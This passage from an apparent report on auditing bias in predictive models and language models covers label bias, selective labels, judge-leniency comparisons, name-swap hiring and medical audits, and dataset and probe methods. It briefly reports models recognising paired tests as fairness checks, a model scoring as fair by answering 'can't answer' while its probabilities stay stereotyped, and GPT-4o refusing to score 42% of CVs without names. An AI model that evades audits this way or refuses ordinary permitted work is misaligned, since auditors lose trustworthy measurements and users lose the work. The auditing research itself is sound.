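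Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit six offences a year on average, and police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. One person from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year. The first probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. Unusually low or high numbers tend to move back towards the average, so the best guess for next year might be five offences for the first person and seven for the second. At the same arrest rates, that means 2.5 expected arrests for the first person and 1.75 for the second.

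A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who is likely to commit fewer crimes. A model given only the arrest records will give both people the same score, which is also wrong but doesn't rank the person likely to commit fewer crimes as the higher risk.

The general rule compares two relationships. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the extra input and X the inputs already in the model. For a model that is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting Y if

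E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

In the example, living in the first neighbourhood goes with more arrests but fewer offences among people with the same record.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on a synthetic version of the health-cost data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. So a developer who has no better label may still be able to reduce the bias by removing inputs.

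The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the true outcome, which the developer usually doesn't have. In a test on 25,918 people arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019, the researchers had to simulate who would reoffend. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including it was better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Extra inputs also generally help when errors in the label are random.

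### Selective labels

Sometimes the outcome is missing. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn whether the defendants it detained would have returned for trial. Outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision are called selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in research on diagnostic testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

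A model trained only on recorded outcomes can be badly wrong about people whose outcomes were never recorded. For example, judges might release young defendants only if a parent comes to court, while nobody records who came. Most of the released defendants return for trial, so the model learns to rate young people as low-risk. If the court follows the model's advice, it will start releasing young defendants whose parents did not come. Testing the model on past releases won't expose the mistake, because those defendants all had a parent in court.

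Between 2008 and 2013, judges in New York City released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants before trial. Among those released, 27% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants missed court or were rearrested. The data can't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If none of them would have missed court or been rearrested, the overall rates would be 21% for white defendants and 23% for Black defendants. If all of them would have, the rates would be 45% and 54%. These ranges overlap so much that the data alone can't establish which group had the higher base rate.

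Wide ranges can still be useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a way to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes could make a model defensible. If none could, the method can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. According to the October 2026 draft, applications to real data are still in development.

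To get a single estimate instead of a range, many researchers assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would have had similar outcomes whichever decision they received. They can then give more weight to the released people who most resemble the detained ones. This assumption fails in the courtroom example because judges acted on something outside the records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For instance, if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released people to give more weight to.

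De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' agreement to fill that gap. If experienced staff consistently make the same decision about a type of case, the developer can treat that decision as the label. This makes sense if their agreement comes from knowledge, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it. The danger is real in child protection. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes how outcomes there are available only for the hotline calls that staff chose to pursue.

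### Comparing lenient and strict judges

The most direct solution is to grant the favorable decision to some people at random. A lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. A court can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, but it often assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in judges' leniency to compare a model with human judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. The researcher has the model pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, to detain. That leaves 70 released, the same number as for the strict judge. If 12 of them get into trouble, compared with 15 of the strict judge's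 70, the model made the better choices.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges had similar defendants, so it fails if the court sends the serious cases to one of them. It also can't test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained. Within those limits, random assignment can also help assess fairness. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) summarizes a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and other researchers used random assignment to show that a model could be more accurate than the judges and also reduce racial disparities.

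Arnold and colleagues use random assignment to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct from 26%, 28% and 30% of the people they release. Extending this straight line to a release rate of 100% gives a misconduct rate of 32% for all defendants. With similar estimates for each race and each of the model's inputs, they can compare the scores of Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

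When they applied this to the New York cases, they found that a conventional risk model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An earlier paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), found a larger difference in release recommendations. A machine-learning model recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with identical potential, although race was not an input. This explained 77% of the overall gap in its recommendations. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributed two-thirds of the gap in human judges' release rates to disparate impact. The researchers built the models in these papers themselves, so the results are not audits of the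 software New York's courts used.

The 2024 paper also tries a correction. If Black defendants have, say, 0.3 more past convictions on average than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the researchers subtract 0.3 from each Black defendant's count before training. Doing this for every input removed the disparity, and the new model's average squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. They call this a "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from accounting for the detained defendants, which reduced the error by about 12.5% on its own and barely changed the racial disparity. In this case, selective labels mostly made the model less accurate, and the disparity came from the inputs.

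### When the judge comparison fails

Random assignment is the easiest assumption to check. In New York, defendants arrested at the same time and place had similar recorded characteristics whichever judge they got. It's harder to be sure that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges also set conditions that help people return to court, their defendants will look safer than they are.

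The straight line is another assumption. In the example, the judge who releases 90 of 100 people sees misconduct from 27 of them. The ten who were not released could add zero to ten cases, so the true rate is between 27% and 37%. The estimate of 32% amounts to a guess that half of the ten would have misbehaved. If judges are good at spotting the most dangerous people, this guess is too low. No judge in New York released everyone, but some released 85% or more, so for those judges the guess covers at most 15% of people.

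Judges may also differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The one who finds the most people liable catches 95% of the negligent and wrongly blames 5% of the careful. The one who finds the fewest liable catches 55% and wrongly blames 45%. The first judge is more accurate, so it would be a mistake to treat that judge as merely stricter. In bail cases, differences like this could mean that no single line fits the judges well, which would make the estimate unreliable.

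Finally, decision-makers have to disagree about similar cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes this one of its formal conditions. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, concludes that a CV-screening model can remove the human bias in its training data only if the human decisions were inconsistent enough. If every recruiter rejects graduates of a certain college, there is no record of how well those graduates would have performed. A lender whose staff all follow the same software has this problem too, so these methods may become harder to use as decision support spreads.

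### Checking against a second outcome

Comparing judges can fill in missing outcomes but can't correct recorded ones that are wrong. Misconduct in the New York data includes rearrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. Arnold and colleagues got similar results for their corrected model when they counted only missed court dates. This is reassuring because missed court dates depend much less on policing than rearrests do.

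A more general check is to measure the outcome again in a way that doesn't share the first measure's bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two examples from policing. One team used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people were speeding, and found that the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for speeding. Another used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and found that police arrested Black people for drug delivery at higher rates than white people because officers concentrated on certain areas.

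The second measure needs to cover comparable people, and its errors must not follow the same pattern as the first measure's. Convictions are a poor check on arrests, for example, because both usually begin with the police. The laboratory results in the health-cost study are a better check on spending, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

When no suitable second measure exists, an auditor can collect one for a small sample. The clinic at the start of this section could ask doctors to examine 300 people from each group, chosen at random from those the model did not flag. The doctors would expect to find about 7 people who needed care in group A and 27 in group B. Scaling these numbers up to everyone the model did not flag gives about 19 and 79 missed patients, close to the true 20 and 80. The estimate would be wrong if many people in group B refused the examination, or if the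 doctors overlooked the same symptoms they had failed to record before.

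## What can be learned by changing only a person's apparent group?

When a model gives two groups different results, the people in those groups may also differ in ways that matter to the decision, and biased records can make it hard to tell whether they do. An auditor can remove that doubt with a paired test, which gives the model two versions of one case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan or done well in the job, because both versions describe the same person.

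Economists developed the method to study employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under distinctively white or Black names. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between the two groups when they applied to the same employer. A human recruiter would notice two CVs that were identical except for the name, but a model can judge them in separate sessions with no memory of the first.

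### Running the test

The auditor first chooses whether to signal the person's group with a stated label ("Black woman"), a pronoun, a name or membership of a club. Real CVs usually contain names, but a test with one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from that of the particular name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used twelve pairs of Japanese first names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 different full names for each group.

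The test also needs cases where the decision could change, because a model may accept every version of a very strong candidate. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes including both suitable and unsuitable candidates, so that the test can also show whether a favoured name helps an unqualified candidate.

Next, the auditor runs the same version more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Setting the model to pick its most likely words reduces this noise but doesn't always remove it. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports that one hosted model with that setting still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time.

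The noise makes a raw count of flips misleading. Suppose a model shortlists a borderline candidate 55% of the time under one name and 45% of the time under another. Two runs with different names will disagree 50.5% of the time, but two runs with the same name will disagree 49.5% of the time anyway. If p and q are the chances of a yes under each name, then

flip rate = average disagreement with the same name + (p − q)²

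A real difference of ten points therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. The direction of the flips is much more informative. Here are the results for 1,000 pairs in which each CV appears once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B:

| | Yes under B's name | No under B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under A's name | 480 | 60 |
| No under A's name | 30 | 430 |

McNemar's test uses only the 90 pairs that flipped. If the name made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

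(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about twice in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.002). The net effect is 30 decisions in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. If 500 decisions had flipped one way and 470 the other, the net effect would still be 3 points, but the statistic would be only 0.9, and chance produces a value at least that large about one time in three. A statistically clear effect can also be small. Here the impact ratio is 51/54, or 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

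The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used each job advert for four pairs, so they also checked their results by resampling whole adverts. Auditors who make many comparisons also need a stricter threshold, since about 5 in every 100 comparisons will have p below 0.05 even if group has no effect.

### What the hiring audits found

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes one of the best-known audits of language models in hiring, which dates from 2024. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. They put 554 CVs under the names of Black and white men and women, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% that matched each job best. CVs with white names did better in 85.1% of the tests, and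 those with Black names in 8.6%. CVs with Black men's names never did better than those with white men's names. To match the population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black names, so name frequency may explain part of the difference.

Newer chat models mostly show smaller effects, often in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, based on real adverts for entry-level jobs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a net effect of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later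 models they tested for sex bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear effect for race or sex.

The preference for women also appears in Japanese, although women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 American CVs to the standard Japanese format and asked five models to score them out of 10. The same CV scored 0.16 points higher on average under a woman's name. The effect was clear in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

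Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and sex barely helped, leaving a difference of 0.14 points. Deleting the name inevitably removed almost all of the difference, because the two versions were then the same text. However, GPT-4o refused to score 42% of the CVs with the name blanked out.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names were probably within half a percentage point of each other. To test their method, they also planted artificial biases of known size. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the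 smallest, so slight biases could have gone unnoticed, particularly in lending and triage. The test also used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

### Why do the studies disagree about who benefits?

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected for a bias in the original text and then came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training to test it, and the early part of the trend is based on a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence for that model is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.9 points, while Hoffstedde and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested.

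Results differ partly because models are asked different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 CVs to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other older models. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, yet most offered women less pay. When asked for a salary, a model may rely more heavily on what it has learned about actual pay, which is lower for women.

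Keita and colleagues also found a pay gap, using 2,484 CVs and five models. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male version of the CVs, by 1% to 2.8%. But the male version also described the candidate with words like "decisive" and the female version with words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, both versions had the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

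The wording of a job advert can change which sex language models score higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models that anyone can download to score how well jobs suited otherwise identical male and female candidates. For adverts with words like "competitive", women averaged 6.72 out of 10 and men 6.85. For adverts with words like "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11.

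They also compared adverts that welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds with adverts that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit".

| Advert | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Exclusionary | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that exclusionary wording penalises non-white candidates, because their scores fell the most. However, white candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, so the exclusionary adverts mostly removed an advantage that the models had given non-white candidates. They also stated each candidate's race outright, which may make a model more careful than a name would.

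Finally, a model may respond to the layout of the question. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any group signal seemed to. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found much larger effects in structured decision models, which choose from a list and attach a probability instead of writing text. They tested these alongside ordinary language models on questions about social groups. Swapping the order of two options changed between 0% and 73% of the answers, depending on the model and topic, while repeating the questions changed only about 0.5%.

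Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked an ordinary model whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second, and it answered yes almost every time. An audit that always put the stereotypical sentence first would have made the model look extremely prejudiced, while the reverse order would have made it look unprejudiced. They therefore recommend asking every question in both orders.

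So many things affect an audit's result that a single audit is a poor basis for choosing the fairest model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models and found that the models ranked as most biased differed from test to test.

### Changing the patient instead of the applicant

Medical audits use the same method with descriptions of patients. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a later audit. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details but different social descriptions, and the models gave more than 1.7 million answers in total.

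*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified them.

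A paired test can show that changing the patient's description changed the recommendation, but a clinician has to judge which recommendation was right. The change may help the patient, as faster care can, or hurt them, as an unnecessary invasive procedure can. Homelessness can also be a good reason to change a plan, for instance if the patient has nowhere to recover after an operation.

Newer models seem less racially biased, at least in decisions about pain. American doctors have tended to undertreat pain in patients from ethnic minorities, so a model could easily have learned to do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models with various settings, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 56 cases stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons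 with a white male patient showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

Average pain ratings were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and the first experiment, with four models, couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white man got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

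This doesn't overturn the findings of Omar and colleagues, because Young and Matthews tested only pain and didn't vary housing, income or sexual orientation. They also cite a triage audit that judged changes in priority by the patients' actual outcomes. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes, but mentions of race, language or insurance did not. So some of the social biases may well persist in models that pass a test for race.

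### What a paired test can miss

Names signal more than race and sex. Keita and colleagues point out that they also suggest education, income and citizenship, and because first names go in and out of fashion, they can suggest age. A model that marks down a particular name may be reacting to any of these. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared different signals for the same group (names, dialect, past conversations and stated labels) in three models and found that they changed the answers in different ways, so a model that passes a name test could still be biased against people who write in a dialect.

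Edited cases can also be unrealistic. Changing a patient's sex may make a diagnosis impossible, and several identical CVs under different names are obviously a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked the identical candidates equally every time, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence of how the models treat race. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of candidates with different qualifications, which the models rarely recognised as a test.

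A model can also look fair by refusing to choose. Jev, a commercial decision model that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested, answered "can't answer" or the equivalent to 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, so its bias score was close to zero. But its probabilities still leaned towards stereotypes. Asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave 64% to "can't answer", 36% to the judge and nothing to the cook. An employer who ranked candidates by such probabilities would reintroduce the bias.

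Changing a person's apparent group sometimes affects a model's wording rather than its decision. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. Changing the name left the facts mostly the same but altered the evaluative language, especially in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less consistent but did not regularly favour one group. An audit that measured only the average gap between groups could miss this effect.

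Proxies are a more basic problem. The hypothetical lender's model used only an applicant's district, so changing the name would never change its decision. It would pass a name test despite favouring group A by four to one. A paired test measures only the effect of what the auditor changed, so an auditor still needs to compare selection rates among real applicants.

### Which feature changed the decision?

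When a decision flips, the auditor can look for the cause by changing one feature at a time, such as the name, the pronoun or the club. Two features may each be too weak to change the decision alone but strong enough together, so the auditor should also test combinations. The model's explanation may omit the factor that mattered (an unverbalised bias), so asking for its reasons isn't enough. Researchers can also leave the CV unchanged and edit the model's internal representation of race or sex.

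*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that use tabular data. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their proxies, sets them to the values of the favoured group, and scores the person again. If the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision for review. A simpler model then estimates how many points each listed feature contributed.

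Barach tested this on a model trained to predict high incomes from census data, as a stand-in for hiring software. One applicant's score rose from 28.1, which meant rejection, to 66.3 after the change. The explanation attributed 9.8 points of the increase to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to 21.5 of about 38 points, which leaves almost half of the increase unexplained.

Checking the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would have found 55% of the people who lost out because of the listed features. This result is weaker than it sounds because Barach used the same recalculation to define who had lost out. Reversing all the flagged decisions raised women's impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45, well short of 0.8. Education and working hours also differed between men and women, but Barach classed them as legitimate qualifications, so the audit left their effects in place.

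## Can the training data or the model's internals show what was learned?

Group comparisons and paired tests use only a model's outputs. An auditor with the training data can look for the cause of a bias before anyone trains a model, and one with access to the model's internals can examine how it processes information about race or sex.

### Scoring the training data

ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin photographs from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one often put a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A model could learn to treat the camera or the ruler as a sign of cancer, which would make it less reliable on phone photographs.

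Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such shortcuts, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor lists the attributes recorded for each case, such as the patient's age or the clinic, and the tool gives each attribute two scores.

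The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose each clinic supplied half the photographs, and 50% of one clinic's photographs show cancer compared with 10% of the other's. Knowing which clinic a photograph came from reduces the average uncertainty about its label from 0.88 bits to 0.73 bits, a difference of 0.15 bits. G-AUDIT then adjusts this difference for the number of categories.

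The second score is detectability. A model receives the photograph but not the clinic's name, so the clinic can mislead it only if the photograph contains clues to which clinic it came from. G-AUDIT divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part to predict the attribute from the input, and applies it to the part left out. It repeats this until every case has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Detectability measures how much those predictions reveal about the true attribute.

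However, a model might predict the clinic from the cancer itself. When the disease causes what appears in the input, G-AUDIT avoids this by training separate predictors for malignant and benign cases. It doesn't split cases by outcome when the inputs cause the outcome, as an illness can cause death, because doing so can create a false association. Among patients who died, for example, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in general.

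### What G-AUDIT found, and what it can't see

Drenkow and colleagues first tried the tool on a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

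The biggest risks came from attributes such as image size, not from characteristics of the patients. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, and the original size remained detectable even after the researchers resized every photograph to the same dimensions.

The scores don't measure how much harm a shortcut could do, so the researchers also estimated a worst case. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how strongly it correlated with cancer, and trained a model on each version. They then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. With a mark as informative as the year or the image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. A real shortcut is unlikely to mislead on every image from a new clinic, so the actual loss should be smaller.

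The text data were 5,201 passages from medical records, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

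In a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it is a sign of severe illness and may also reflect how a hospital works. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a useful clinical feature from a shortcut, so someone who knows the field has to judge each attribute it flags.

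It also can't score an attribute that nobody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have automatically found a well-known shortcut in chest X-rays, where models recognised a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. But that would work only if someone had recorded which patients had drains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead builds detectors for particular image properties. These detectors need no records, though an auditor still has to think of each property, such as sharpness, first. They showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

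The tool takes the labels as correct, so it can't detect that doctors have underdiagnosed one group. Skin colour's utility of zero means only that skin colour didn't predict the cancer label. A model could still do badly on dark skin if the collection had few examples of it.

### Repairing health records

G-AUDIT leaves the repair to the developer. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) describes a workflow for structured health records that tries to combine the audit with corrections. It checks for underrepresented groups, proxies, faulty or missing entries, and changes over time. The researchers did not run the correction for proxies because the planned thresholds were unavailable, and they did not run the one for changes over time because their main dataset had no dates or hospital names. The missing proxy correction matters because models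 can learn a patient's race from vital signs alone, as Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025).

In the main test, models used data from 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The corrected model gave more weight to underrepresented racial groups and had extra inputs marking missing values. The largest gap in selection rates between racial groups fell from 0.206 to 0.124. However, the lowest group's true positive rate fell from 44% to 29% of the highest group's, though both figures are imprecise because some groups were small. On a second dataset, of synthetic insurance claims, the gap in selection rates rose slightly, from 0.693 to 0.730.

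An earlier version of the paper claimed that the workflow improved accuracy and fairness together, but the authors withdrew the claim when a new run didn't reproduce it. A developer can find a gap in the data and evidently still not know which repair will help.

### Can a model recognise race in an X-ray?

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally assume don't reveal it. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray models also worked on images from other hospitals.

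The researchers couldn't work out how the image models recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size with only 0.65. The image models still recognised race after the researchers dimmed the bones, removed any one-ninth of the picture, or filtered it until no anatomy was visible.

This may not be true of every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were less accurate on race and did not generalise well to another institution. The race predictions seemed to depend on other differences between the groups of patients.

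A model that learned to recognise race while being trained to find disease would be more worrying than one trained to recognise race. In an earlier draft of the X-ray study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers replaced the final layer of a disease model and trained only the new layer to predict race, leaving the rest of the model frozen. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients. They concluded that disease models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

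### Why encoding an attribute doesn't prove that the model uses it

A small classifier trained on a model's internal features, like that new final layer, is called a probe. If the probe can predict an attribute, the features encode it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that a probe's success is weak evidence about the model's decisions. They trained probes for race on features from four networks, including one trained only on ordinary photographs and one with random weights.

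| Source of the features | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet a probe could predict race from its features as accurately as from the disease model's. A successful probe therefore doesn't show whether a model uses an attribute, though a failed one is evidence that it doesn't.

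A model's internal features can encode a patient's group even if its disease score doesn't use that information. Suppose a model has two features, a and b, and calculates the score as a + b, while a probe reads the group from a − b. One patient has a = 3 and b = 1, and another has a = 1 and b = 3. The probe correctly puts them in different groups, with readings of 2 and −2, but both have a disease score of 4.

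Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that disease models actually used race. They trained one model to predict disease, race and sex together, and it was no better at finding disease than a model trained on disease alone. The features that best separated racial groups in the combined model mostly varied independently of those that separated sick patients from healthy ones. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

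They also rebalanced the test data so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. This largely removed the differences in error rates for "no finding", the label for an X-ray without visible disease, but the models still missed fluid around the lungs more often in Black patients. So a disparity can remain even when there is little sign that a model uses race. Rebalancing also can't correct wrong labels, and in one of the two collections, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*).

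Newer medical foundation models, which learn general features from large image collections before developers adapt them to particular tasks, also encode demographics. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested probes on several foundation models. For DINOv2, a general image model, the AUC was 0.76 for race and 0.98 for sex. For RAD-DINO, a version adapted to chest X-rays, it was 0.78 for race and almost exactly 1 for sex. Medical training added very little, which supports Glocker and colleagues' objection. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* points out that there is much less direct evidence that encoded attributes drive these models' diagnoses than that the models encode them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes the differences between groups to the shared decision threshold, which can be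 changed without retraining the model.

### Why corrections failed at other hospitals

Some evidence points the other way. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured how well a probe could predict the attribute from each model's features, and how much more often the model missed illness in one group than in another. Models that encoded more about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models trained to predict "no finding", and 0.71 for race in models trained to detect fluid around the lungs.

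These correlations can't establish that the encoding caused the gaps. The one for age is especially hard to interpret because older people are ill more often. But the pattern is difficult to dismiss entirely, and it gives developers a reason to try removing the information.

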